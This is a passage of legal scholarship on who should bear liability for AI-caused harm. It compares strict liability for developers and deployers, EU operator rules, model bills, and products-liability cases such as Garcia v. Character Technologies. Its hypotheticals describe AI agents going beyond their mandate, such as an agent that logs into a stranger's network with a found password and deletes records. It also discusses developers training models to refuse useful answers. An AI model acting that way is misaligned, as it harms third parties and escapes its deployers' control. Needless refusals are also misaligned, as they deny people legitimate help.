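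On one reading, D is operating M. The Fifth Circuit wrote that Louisiana courts had imposed liability on "the person using the instrument that occasioned the injury", and D runs the instrument every time. D is comparable to a blasting contractor, who carries on the activity by firing the charge even if the landowner chooses where to blast. Porcaro comes close to this reading when he suggests that the hosting provider and the user might each be liable for the whole sum. He expects someone to bring such a case, perhaps over a scam that relied on a cloud-hosted model. He also sees the kind of harm as an obstacle, since courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of financial loss or stolen data.

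On the other reading, D sells a service and the customer uses it. The customer chooses the task, and D's machines respond automatically, usually without any employee knowing what the task is. A shooting range that lends guns by the hour keeps possession of them, but most people would say the customer is using the gun. Possession is also not always enough for liability. Ramakrishnan cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court said that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when a third party takes it and uses it illegally. The Louisiana utility ran its own power lines but still avoided strict liability. Showing that D operates M would therefore overcome the objection that D is only a seller, but not the objection about other people's misconduct.

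Which reading fits better depends on what M is doing. If M explains a chemical process and the customer later makes a poison, the customer has carried out most of the dangerous activity, and D looks more like a seller. If M is running as an agent and breaks into a hospital's network without anyone asking it to, there may be no human user who could be said to have done the dangerous thing instead of D. The technical arrangement also matters. Some agents only write commands, which software on the customer's computer then carries out. In other products, the developer also hosts the browser or terminal that the agent works in, so the whole break-in is run from machines the developer controls, and it would be hard to describe that as a sale.

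On the operating reading, strict liability falls on whoever hosts the model. D would be liable for what M does through D's interface. If U downloaded M and offered its own version to the public, U would be strictly liable for that version, and D would be liable only for negligence. D could also avoid strict liability for later harm by publishing M's weights and closing its own service, although it would then have less control over the danger. A statute could prevent this by defining deployment as making a model available by any means. The gun cases would again be an obstacle for a court trying to do the same, because someone who publishes weights has given up control of the model.

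### The coding tutor and the e-mail program

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability for offering a model would cover far too much. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. In another example, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of e-mails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to more computers. In both cases, the harm might not have happened without the model. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay on that ground alone, but a general rule of strict liability for misuse would require courts to do so.

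He is more concerned that strict liability would stop the model from giving useful answers. Suppose someone asks M about the safe dose of a common medicine. In this invented example, an answer is worth $5 to the person asking and earns D one cent, but one answer in a million contributes to a death or injury costing $1 million. The expected harm is $1 per answer, so each answer has a net value to society of $4. Under strict liability, D loses 99 cents per answer on average, which gives it a reason to train M to refuse. Under negligence, D pays only if giving such answers was unreasonable, and with these figures it was not.

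Weil and Shavell would use subsidies to compensate developers for benefits they cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change a developer's decision about whether to give a particular answer. If D received a grant of $1 billion a year, refusing the dosage question would still save it 99 cents. Only a payment tied to that type of answer would help, and he doubts that any legislature could design such payments for everything a general-purpose model does. His objection is weaker where D can charge according to risk. A company that pays for an agent to manage its network might accept a price that covers the expected damage, but someone asking a chatbot about a painkiller probably would not.

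Defenders of strict liability can answer the tutor and e-mail examples by confining the rule to harm that results from dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens without human help is an abnormally dangerous capability, and that nobody could plausibly say the same of sending e-mails quickly. Under this narrower rule, D would be liable for a theft by a pupil of its coding tutor only if D had been negligent, but it could be strictly liable if M broke into the wallet on its own. Ramakrishnan objects that most misuse is more ordinary, so negligence law would still have to deal with it, and that the boundary is hard to draw, for instance between finding flaws in complicated code and finding them in simple code.

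People who favour such limits also disagree about what is dangerous. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, supports strict liability for some uses of AI but not for all harm that AI causes. Her main example is a widely used tool that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured white patients over Black ones. She says the tool arguably meets the Second Restatement's six-factor test. A rule written with pathogens and cyberattacks in mind would probably not cover it.

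Limiting the rule to dangerous capabilities does not solve the seller problem either. Burkett's lawsuit concerned only small, easily concealed handguns, and he lost because the defendants had sold the gun, not fired it. The Tenth Circuit found one decision that had made a gun manufacturer strictly liable, *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985). In that case, Maryland's highest court refused to treat firearms in general as ultrahazardous, but it held makers of "Saturday Night Specials" liable because those cheap, easily hidden guns were useful mainly to criminals. Maryland's legislature later overturned the result by statute.

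## Operation as the covered activity: deployers of autonomous agents

An operation rule would make C, the deployer, strictly liable because C set the agent running. C picked the task, gave the agent the passwords and decided which systems it could reach. C would have kept the savings if everything had gone well. D, which sold C the model, knew little of this. It sells the same model to thousands of customers, most of whom do nothing dangerous with it.

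This rule is closer than the earlier ones to how US courts treat explosives, because C is in the position of the contractor who fires the charge. It also avoids the objection that defeated the gun cases, since C uses the agent instead of selling it.

C also decides how much of the activity there is. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at Vienna who worked on a 2019 expert report for the European Commission, compares two owners of the same model of self-driving car. One takes it to work every day and the other takes it shopping once a week. The commuter exposes other people to many times the risk, and the carmaker doesn't control how often either owner uses the car. Similarly, C chooses whether to run one agent for an hour or a thousand agents around the clock. If C has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to consider whether running another agent is worth the added risk.

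The comparison with blasting is weaker when the agent does something C never asked for. A blaster knows roughly what a charge will do, and the rock breaks near where he drilled. C might ask an agent to chase unpaid invoices and find that it has broken into somebody's network. Although C set the agent running, D's training had a lot to do with the break-in.

### The European Parliament's two operators

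The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) dealt with this by recognising two kinds of operator. In this resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a regulation, and included a full text for it. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

A front-end operator has some control over a risk connected with an AI system's operation and benefits from that operation. The resolution compares this operator to a car's owner. A back-end operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, so it also has some control over the risk. In the running example, C is the front-end operator. D, which hosts M and keeps updating it, looks like the back-end operator.

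Both would be strictly liable for high-risk systems, which the Commission would list in an annex and review at least every six months. Operators could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Their only general defence would be force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond their control. For systems not on the list, the law would presume the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed updates.

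It is unclear whether the list would have included C's agent. The European Parliament was mainly worried about systems that endanger people at random, such as passers-by in a public square, and less about systems like surgical robots, whose patients have usually consented. An agent with open access to the internet arguably belongs in the first group, because nobody knows in advance whose network it will reach. But until the Commission listed such agents, their victims would generally have had only a claim based on presumed fault.

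If a system had two operators, the victim could collect the full compensation from either. The one that paid could then recover part of it from the other, in proportion to how much control each had over the risk. If one operator could not pay its share, the other had to cover it.

The regulation might not have covered D. A back-end operator that was also a "producer" under the EU's Product Liability Directive would be liable under that directive instead, so the victim would have to prove a defect. D both makes and hosts M, so if a court treated M as a product, which the directive then in force left unclear, C could be the only party strictly liable. The regulation would still cover D if D ran an agent itself and nobody else operated that agent.

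The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-material harm that led to economic loss. All the victims of one operation of the system had to share these amounts. If C's agent shut down a hospital's computers and ten patients died, each with a claim worth €1 million, their families would get €200,000 each. The proposal made insurance compulsory, and caps make operators easier to insure, but once claims exceed the cap, each victim gets less as the number of victims grows.

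### What became of the proposal

In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which kept liability based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the bill, the proposal would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped victims prove their claims without making C or D strictly liable.

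The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, reported that some lawmakers and member states had tried to save it. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) explains that the Commission saw no prospect of agreement and said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach. In December the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

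The EU therefore has no general rule of strict liability for people who operate AI. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists two main instruments that remain: the AI Act, which sets safety duties, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Otherwise, victims depend on national law.

Operator liability survived in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had requested. The study recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, but with a single operator for each system. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits from it, usually the last business in the chain before the victim. Bertolini would abolish the caps, because €2 million may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car crash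 with several victims.

He objects that having several operators does not settle what caused an accident. He imagines a driver with a computer-controlled prosthetic arm who goes off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly. If each operator is liable only for the risk it controlled, the family has to sue all of them to be sure of suing the right one. Making each operator liable for everything means they all have to insure against the same accident.

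Bertolini would rather have one party pay and then sue the others. An operator that has paid for many accidents with the same cause can combine them into one lawsuit against the manufacturer, a lawsuit most individual victims could not afford. He would also accept a version that used the AI Act's categories and made either the provider or the deployer liable, depending on the facts of each case. In C's case, C would be liable as the deployer.

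Bertolini thinks reputation and safety regulation do more than liability to make products safe, and he wants strict liability mainly so that victims get paid without long and costly litigation. Shavell and Weil, by contrast, want it largely because it changes what people do. If Bertolini is right about deterrence, then when deciding who should be liable, it matters less who could have prevented the accident and more who is easy to identify and able to buy insurance.

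### Who controls an agent?

Wendehorst, who introduced the term "back-end operator", does not think the person running an AI system should always be the one held strictly liable. Most EU countries already hold car owners or keepers strictly liable for accidents, and she would keep that rule whether or not the car contains AI. For new kinds of system, where the danger comes from the AI itself, she would make the back-end operator or the producer liable. She argues that as a system becomes more autonomous, control shifts to whoever writes and updates its algorithms. She would never apply this kind of strict liability to consumers, who cannot be expected to follow a list that changes every six months and adjust their insurance.

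No earlier device subject to strict liability does what C's agent does, so her reasoning points to D. She would also extend strict liability to damage to data and networks, which she treats as a modern form of physical damage.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, starts instead from the rule that an employer pays for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the person or company behind an AI system should be strictly liable on the same basis, since the system has no money of its own. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, identifies that party (the "principal") as whoever is best able to influence the system through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a system's development, the principal will often be the developer, but she expects it to be the operator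 or owner more often as use spreads. If there are several principals, she would let the victim collect full damages from any of them.

Both scholars rely on control, but they expect it to move in opposite directions. Wendehorst expects C to decide less as M becomes more autonomous and plans more steps for itself. Lior expects that once agents are widely used, the people in a position to watch them will mostly be their users. Both can be true of the same agent, since D's training influences whether M will use a password it finds, and C decides whether to leave passwords where M can find them.

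Employers can usually avoid liability if an employee was on what lawyers call a frolic, meaning personal business unrelated to the job. Lior thinks an AI agent cannot go on a frolic because humans have coded its purposes into it. That describes M poorly, since M learned its behaviour in training and may do things that neither D nor C wanted. A better reason for denying C this defence is that the victim of an employee's frolic can at least sue the employee, but nobody can sue M.

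### Why the ARCH Act exempts deployers

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the ARCH Act, takes the opposite approach. Only frontier developers in the model's chain of development can be liable under it. The bill expressly exempts deployers, businesses that build a model into their own products, and end users, provided they are independent of the developer. C would lose this protection if it were a subsidiary of D and under the same day-to-day management. Even with the exemption, C could still be liable for negligence or under any other existing law.

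The bill's findings give two reasons: no deployer could absorb or insure against catastrophic harm, and deployers have "limited ability to test or safeguard" the underlying model.

The insurance argument is a good one for the disasters the bill covers. If a company with $5 million in assets causes $1 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most half a cent per dollar under strict liability. Strict liability also does little to deter the company, since a far smaller judgment would already bankrupt it.

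The argument about testing is only partly convincing. C cannot retrain M or examine how D built it, but C can restrict what the agent can do. It can give the agent a copy of its data, block connections to outside systems or have an employee approve risky steps. None of this requires C to understand M. The word "limited" in the findings is accurate, but the exemption has no corresponding limit. If C gave an agent unrestricted control of a power station, it would still owe nothing under the Act, and the victims would have to show that C was negligent.

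### An agent damages a stranger's network

Suppose C is a wholesaler that uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on M, which D hosts, and C gives the agent access to e-mail, accounting software and a shared drive. The drive contains a list of passwords that an employee brought from a previous job. One password gives access to the network of S, a freight company that has never dealt with C. The agent logs in to look for a customer's address and deletes S's shipping records, which costs S $2 million. Neither C nor D wanted or expected this.

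The ARCH Act would not apply, because the damage is far below its $1 billion threshold and S's network is not critical infrastructure. The table shows the outcomes under rules that cover ordinary losses of this kind and have no cap.

| Rule | Who pays S | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Operator rule | C | C, unless it can recover from D under their contract or products liability |
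| Developer rule | D | D, unless it can recover from C for negligence |
| Joint rule | C or D, as S chooses | Both: $1.2 million for C and $0.8 million for D if C had 60% of the control |

If C had only $500,000 and no insurance, S would be $1.5 million short under the operator rule. Under either of the other two rules, D would have to pay S in full. The 2020 proposal would have limited S's recovery to €1 million, even with two solvent operators.

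To compare the incentives, suppose D has 1,000 customers like C, each with a 1% chance per year of an accident costing $2 million. The expected annual loss is $20,000 per customer, or $20 million overall. Each customer could prevent half of its accidents by having an employee approve every login to an outside system, for $8,000 a year. D could prevent the other half by training M to leave other people's files alone, for $1 million a year. Both precautions are worth taking, since the first prevents $10,000 a year in expected losses per customer and the second prevents $10 million a year overall.

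Under the operator rule, C introduces the approvals because they save it $2,000 more than they cost. D saves nothing directly by retraining M, so it has a reason to do so only if customers will pay more for a safer model or are likely to sue D for what they have had to pay. Retraining would cost just $1,000 per customer, but C might not believe D's assurance that it had worked.

Under the developer rule, the developer retrains the model. The customer now has less reason to bother with approvals, although the developer could require them in its terms of service or charge careless customers more. A court could also find the customer negligent for omitting such an easy precaution. But negligence law gives the customer little reason to run fewer agents, and giving operators that reason was one of the main arguments for making them strictly liable.

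The joint rule gives both companies a reason to act, but a weaker one, because each bears only part of the losses. D would bear 40%, so retraining would save it $4 million and still be worthwhile. C would bear 60%, so the approvals would save it only $6,000. That is less than they cost, so C would skip them. A court could correct this by making whoever omitted a worthwhile precaution bear the whole loss, but it would then have to investigate what each company should have done, and strict liability is meant to avoid that inquiry.

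Insurance could improve C's incentives under the operator rule. Lior's *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization* argues that insurance could soften the effect of strict liability on small AI companies, and it could do the same for small deployers. An insurer might also refuse to cover C unless an employee approved outside logins, which would matter even to a company too poor to worry about a $2 million judgment.

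### Is running an agent becoming common usage?

The European Parliament's comparison with car owners supports strict liability in most of Europe, where car owners are already strictly liable. In an American court, it would count against strict liability because it suggests that the activity is in common usage. C would then be liable only for negligence in a state that follows the Third Restatement.

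In 2020, the European Parliament described highly autonomous systems as "very rare". In a McKinsey survey in the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said their organisations were experimenting with them. Since then, agents that send e-mails and make purchases have reached millions of consumers.

That is still far less common than driving. Roughly nine in ten American adults have a driving licence, while 10 million people would be about 4% of adults. McKinsey's respondents also came disproportionately from large companies, and no more than about 10% reported scaling agents in any single business function. Many of those agents probably have narrow permissions and could not do what C's agent did to S. On these figures, a judge could reasonably find that running agents with broad access to outside systems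 is not yet common.

The growth in agent use is a bigger problem for the operator rule than the current level of use. In such a state, strict liability could apply while few companies run agents, then disappear as agents spread and accidents multiply. A legislature could prevent this by naming the activity in a statute. Training frontier models is less likely to have this problem, because few companies do it however many people use the models. Training could still fall outside strict liability, though, because even one company's activity can count as common, as with Shavell's gas pipes.

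## Treating the model as a product instead of an activity

Some scholars and legislators would treat M itself as a product instead of looking for a dangerous activity. A court would then ask whether M was defective, and if it was, D would be liable as its manufacturer. Products liability has no common-usage condition, so a carmaker that sells a car with defective brakes is liable even though driving is common.

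### The case for the product view

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the most prominent defender of this approach. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that products liability has grown by extending to successive new technologies. In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of his car for negligence. Mass production later led courts to hold manufacturers liable even when they had been careful, and the Second Restatement adopted that rule in 1965. A judge who treated M as a product could draw on this case law, but no comparable body of decisions treats AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity.

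The plaintiff would not need to show that M's risks were abnormal or that few companies do what D does. D also could not argue, as the gun makers did, that it had only sold the product, because products liability applies to sellers. The plaintiff could still lose. Burkett sued under products liability too and lost, and a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working as intended.

Liability under the Third Restatement's volume on products, published in 1998, also extends to anyone in the business of selling or distributing them, including wholesalers and retailers. If D went bankrupt, a victim could sue the company that had resold M. Makers of components are liable for defects in their own parts, so D could still be liable if another firm had built M into a chatbot.

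Sharkey thinks a developer could be liable for what others add to its model. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a company that sold turbines without asbestos could have a duty to warn about the asbestos parts that others added later. But the Court limited that duty to products that require the dangerous part, and M does not require anyone to fine-tune it for a harmful purpose.

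She also expects lawsuits to bring out information about risks. Drug companies keep studying a drug after it goes on sale partly because patients can sue over hazards missing from the label, and regulators then learn from what the companies find. Ramakrishnan predicts the opposite for AI, that liability will discourage developers from investigating. The drug example does not settle the disagreement, because federal law separately requires drug companies to update their labels when evidence of a serious hazard appears, and no federal law puts AI developers under a comparable duty.

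### Why much of this law resembles negligence

The plaintiff must show that M was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts recognise three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a flaw in the glass that makes one soda bottle explode. Sellers are strictly liable for such defects, however careful they were. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so one copy will rarely have a defect that the others lack.

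A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it. According to Sharkey, most courts now apply some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, though few courts have adopted this stricter version of the test. For the third kind of defect, failure to warn, courts ask whether the warnings were reasonable.

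Suppose an extra filter on M would prevent $20 million in harm a year. If the filter costs D $30 million a year, a jury weighing costs against benefits should find that M is not defective without it, and the victims get nothing. If the filter costs $10 million a year, M is defective without it and D pays for the harm. Negligence would normally produce the same results. Under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, D would pay the $20 million whatever the filter costs.

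Product liability for a defective design still differs from negligence in who has to prove what. Under a standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless.

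Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test can work against people injured by a product they neither bought nor used. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of fertilizer used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Someone hurt by a criminal's use of M could lose for the same reason, since M would have done what its customer expected.

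Treating a model as a product works least well when the model is dangerous, useful and impossible to make safer. Ramakrishnan notes that courts are generally unwilling to call such a product defective unless it has very little social value. Suppose M speeds up vaccine research but could also help someone design a pathogen, and nobody knows how to block the second use without losing the first. D would probably win a design-defect case, even though strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is meant for this kind of risk, which remains even with reasonable care.

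Other failures are hard to describe as defects. D's monitoring software might flag a customer planning a cyberattack, and the employee who should review the alert might ignore it. M would have worked as designed. D might also give a powerful model to a customer plainly unfit to handle it. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence covers both cases easily, because the jury can consider D's testing, monitoring and choice of customers together.

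Proving a defect is also difficult. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that plaintiffs will ordinarily be unable to prove either negligence or a defect. He thinks the usual argument for strict liability based on this problem is biased. The Future of Life Institute accepts that argument and cites the "significant hurdle" of proving a defect as a reason for the ARCH Act.

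### How courts have classified software and chatbots

Products liability applies only if the model is a product, and courts have traditionally excluded services and ideas from that category. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court refused to apply products liability to the book's contents, although it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products.

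In late 2023, two California courts disagreed about whether to treat social media as a product. A state judge held that the platforms were not products, partly because users experience them differently, but let negligence claims continue. A federal judge considered each feature the plaintiffs complained about and treated several as products. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* that a ride-hailing app was a product.

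Sharkey would ask whether a company mass-produces the software and exposes many people to the same risk. By that test, a general chatbot sold to everyone is a product, while an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. So a customised version of M made by a company like U could fall under negligence even though M itself does not.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters. He became deeply attached to one of the characters and killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued the app's maker and Google, and the defendants argued that the app was not a product.

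The federal trial court in Orlando let most of her claims proceed. It treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the ruling quoted in Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems. The court also let her pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had first built the underlying model.

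Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the court drew an illusory line, because nobody can explain what is wrong with such an app without discussing its output. The line may be easier to draw for agents. When C's agent deleted the freight company's records, the damage came from an action, not from an idea in the agent's output. Goldman also worries that the ruling on Google could make any developer that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. This somewhat overstates the risk, because the plaintiff would still have to prove that the component was defective.

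*Garcia* has limited weight as a precedent. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the mother's allegations as true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered whether the app was a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the court could agree with OpenAI despite *Garcia*.

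### Bills that would settle the question

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue and treat every AI system as a product, with no compute threshold. "Harm" would include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as well as physical injury.

Under the bill, a plaintiff could win in four ways. The first two are to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design or over the warnings, which is effectively negligence. The third is to show that the system did not meet an express promise. The fourth, and the only strict one, is to show that the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer's care is no defence to this claim, and the danger can arise from foreseeable misuse. For design claims, the bill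 also lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that type ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

C would usually avoid liability under this bill. It would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified M or intentionally misused it, and it could be held liable in D's place if D were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss C once D was in the case and able to pay.

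The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model state bill from July 2026, applies only to frontier models. It declares them products whether customers download them or use them online, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else's unforeseeable alteration caused the harm. The Institute's ARCH Act, published the same month, gives victims quite different claims.

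| | ARCH Act | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Dangerous activity | Defective product |
| Who can be liable | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| Harm covered | Catastrophic harm only | Harm that state products law covers |
| What the victim must prove | A frontier model caused the harm | A frontier model was defective and caused the harm |
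| Can careful design and testing defeat the claim? | No | Yes, if they show there was no defect |

If one teenager killed himself after using a chatbot, his family could sue under the product bill but normally not under the ARCH Act. The ARCH Act adds up deaths over twelve months, however, so a hundred such deaths caused by one developer's models in that time would meet its definition of catastrophe.

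C is exempt under the ARCH Act but could be liable under the product bill, which makes deployers jointly liable for a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), first says that only frontier developers are liable, but later says that deployers and distributors can be too. The bill clearly includes deployers and distributors.

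Under the product bill, a court deciding whether M was defective would consider D's testing, security and monitoring, and whether a person could have stopped M in time. Several of these factors depend on whether D's precautions were "reasonable", so the inquiry would again look much like negligence. The bill's evidence rules would help plaintiffs more. D would have to keep records of its tests and of M's behaviour for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt D's case.

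### Harm without a sale

Products liability applies to people who sell or otherwise distribute products. Ramakrishnan considers five situations in which a model could cause harm without a sale, and products liability does not apply in at least four of them, even if the model is a product.

In the first case, D stores M's weights so insecurely that an employee steals them and uses M to kill many people. D has not sold or distributed anything to the employee.

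In the second case, D sends M's weights to a government agency for classified safety testing but takes too few precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts them and uses M to kill. Developers do move weights physically. For example, OpenAI staff once carried them to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Giving a model to an agency for testing is again not a commercial sale.

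In the third case, D decides that M is too dangerous to release and gives a copy only to a trusted outside tester. Someone working for the tester steals the copy and hurts people with it. D would have discovered the problem if it had checked the tester properly, but products liability does not depend on whether it did.

The fourth is open release. A teenager downloads M, and M encourages him to harm himself because D never tested it for that behaviour. If D published M for business reasons, such as to increase demand for something else it sells, a court could treat the release as a commercial distribution. If D had no such motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply.

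Finally, D may never release M. In Ramakrishnan's example, D uses M as a sales agent that talks to people on message boards about D's other chatbots. M tells a psychotic man that his delusions about his brother are true, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no products liability claim because D was selling the other chatbots, not M.

Courts could extend the law to cover these cases, as they already have for businesses that lease goods. But leasing is a commercial transaction, unlike leaving weights on a server. Ramakrishnan also warns of side effects. If publishing a model for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who downloaded M and put it in a small free app would also be a distributor, and everyone in a chain of distribution is liable for a defective product.

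Neither product bill clearly covers a model that its developer has not sold or distributed. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but its strict liability claim requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution". The Institute's bill makes developers of defective models liable without mentioning a sale, and it requires courts to consider whether they protected the weights from theft. That suggests the drafters wanted to cover stolen models. But the bill leaves the meaning of "defective" to each state's existing products law, and a statute like Maine's applies only to someone who sells goods. D would argue that the bill had made M a product without removing the need for a sale. A legislature could prevent this dispute by adding the words "whether or not the developer has sold or distributed the model".

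Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only part of existing tort law that covers all five situations. The duty of care in negligence does not depend on a sale.

But a duty of care does not guarantee compensation. D was careless by assumption in the theft and testing examples, whereas a real victim would have to prove it. Courts also sometimes excuse a defendant when a criminal did the damage. All of his examples involve physical injury. If M had defrauded a stranger on the message board, that person would ordinarily recover nothing, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change the rule on financial loss and to let a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned.

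An activity rule that applied from training onward could also cover all five cases without proof of carelessness. Even if Sharkey's approach works well for models on the market, it cannot do this alone.

### The EU's definition of a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, includes software in its definition of a product, along with electricity and raw materials. Under its recitals, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it is on the user's device or in the cloud, so M would be a product even while D hosted it. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. European courts may therefore face a version of the *Garcia* problem when a chatbot's words cause the harm.

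A manufacturer is liable without fault if its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must normally prove the defect, but courts must presume one in some cases, such as after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for models that behave in ways their developers cannot predict.

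Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the freight company whose records C's agent deleted would get nothing. Individuals cannot claim for property they use exclusively for professional purposes, or for data they use even partly for professional purposes.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If D launched M in Europe in November 2026 and M injured someone in 2028, the old directive would still govern the claim, and it would still be uncertain whether software counts as a product. A substantial modification after the cut-off could bring M under the new rules.

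"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is excluded. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product not yet placed on the market. This second definition could close part of the gap that Ramakrishnan identifies. If D used an unreleased M as a sales agent in its Dublin office, D would arguably have put M into service.

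A case under the old directive, *Veedfald* (2001), supports the same conclusion. Danish hospital staff ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made in another hospital's pharmacy. The hospitals' owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had not left its own medical service. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. However, the claimant was the patient for whom the hospital used the fluid, not a stranger. The directive would still not cover weights that a thief took from storage or intercepted in transit before D had used or supplied M in the EU.

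The directive applies to companies through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, its judges must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot sue a private company under the directive itself.

### Can a model be both?

Under US tort law, the same accident can lead to liability both for a defective product and for an abnormally dangerous activity. Suppose a stick of dynamite goes off early because of a manufacturing flaw, injuring a quarry worker and damaging a house. The worker can sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, and the owner of the house can sue the blasting contractor for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. An AI developer that makes a model and also runs it for customers could face both kinds of claim.

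Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that treating every form of AI as a product, or every form as a service, would usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. They accept that this approach runs against the history of tort law, which has moved from many separate rules towards a more uniform standard of care. They leave open whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like a single subject.

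A legislature could also divide the rules by stage. Strict liability for a dangerous activity could apply while D trains M, stores it and uses it internally, and products liability could replace it once D sells access. But then only victims harmed after sales began would need to prove a defect. D would face stricter liability for a model it used only internally than for one it offered to millions of people, which would give it a reason to release M sooner.

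Letting the activity rule continue after release, alongside products liability, avoids that problem. A state could do this by passing both of the Institute's bills, since each preserves other claims. If M killed 150 people, their families could sue D under the ARCH Act without proving a defect. They could also sue D and C under the product bill if they could prove a defect, but they could collect compensation for the same loss only once. If M killed 50 people and did no other catastrophic damage, only the product bill would apply of the two. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would instead have removed a back-end operator from strict operator liability if it was also the producer.

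Without a statute, calling M a product could still weaken a claim based on a dangerous activity. D could argue that products liability already covers companies that sell dangerous things, and that courts in the gun cases refused to add a second form of strict liability. That argument is much weaker when M does harm before D has sold it to anyone, because the victims then have no products liability claim.

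## How broadly the activity is defined decides whether the legal test is met

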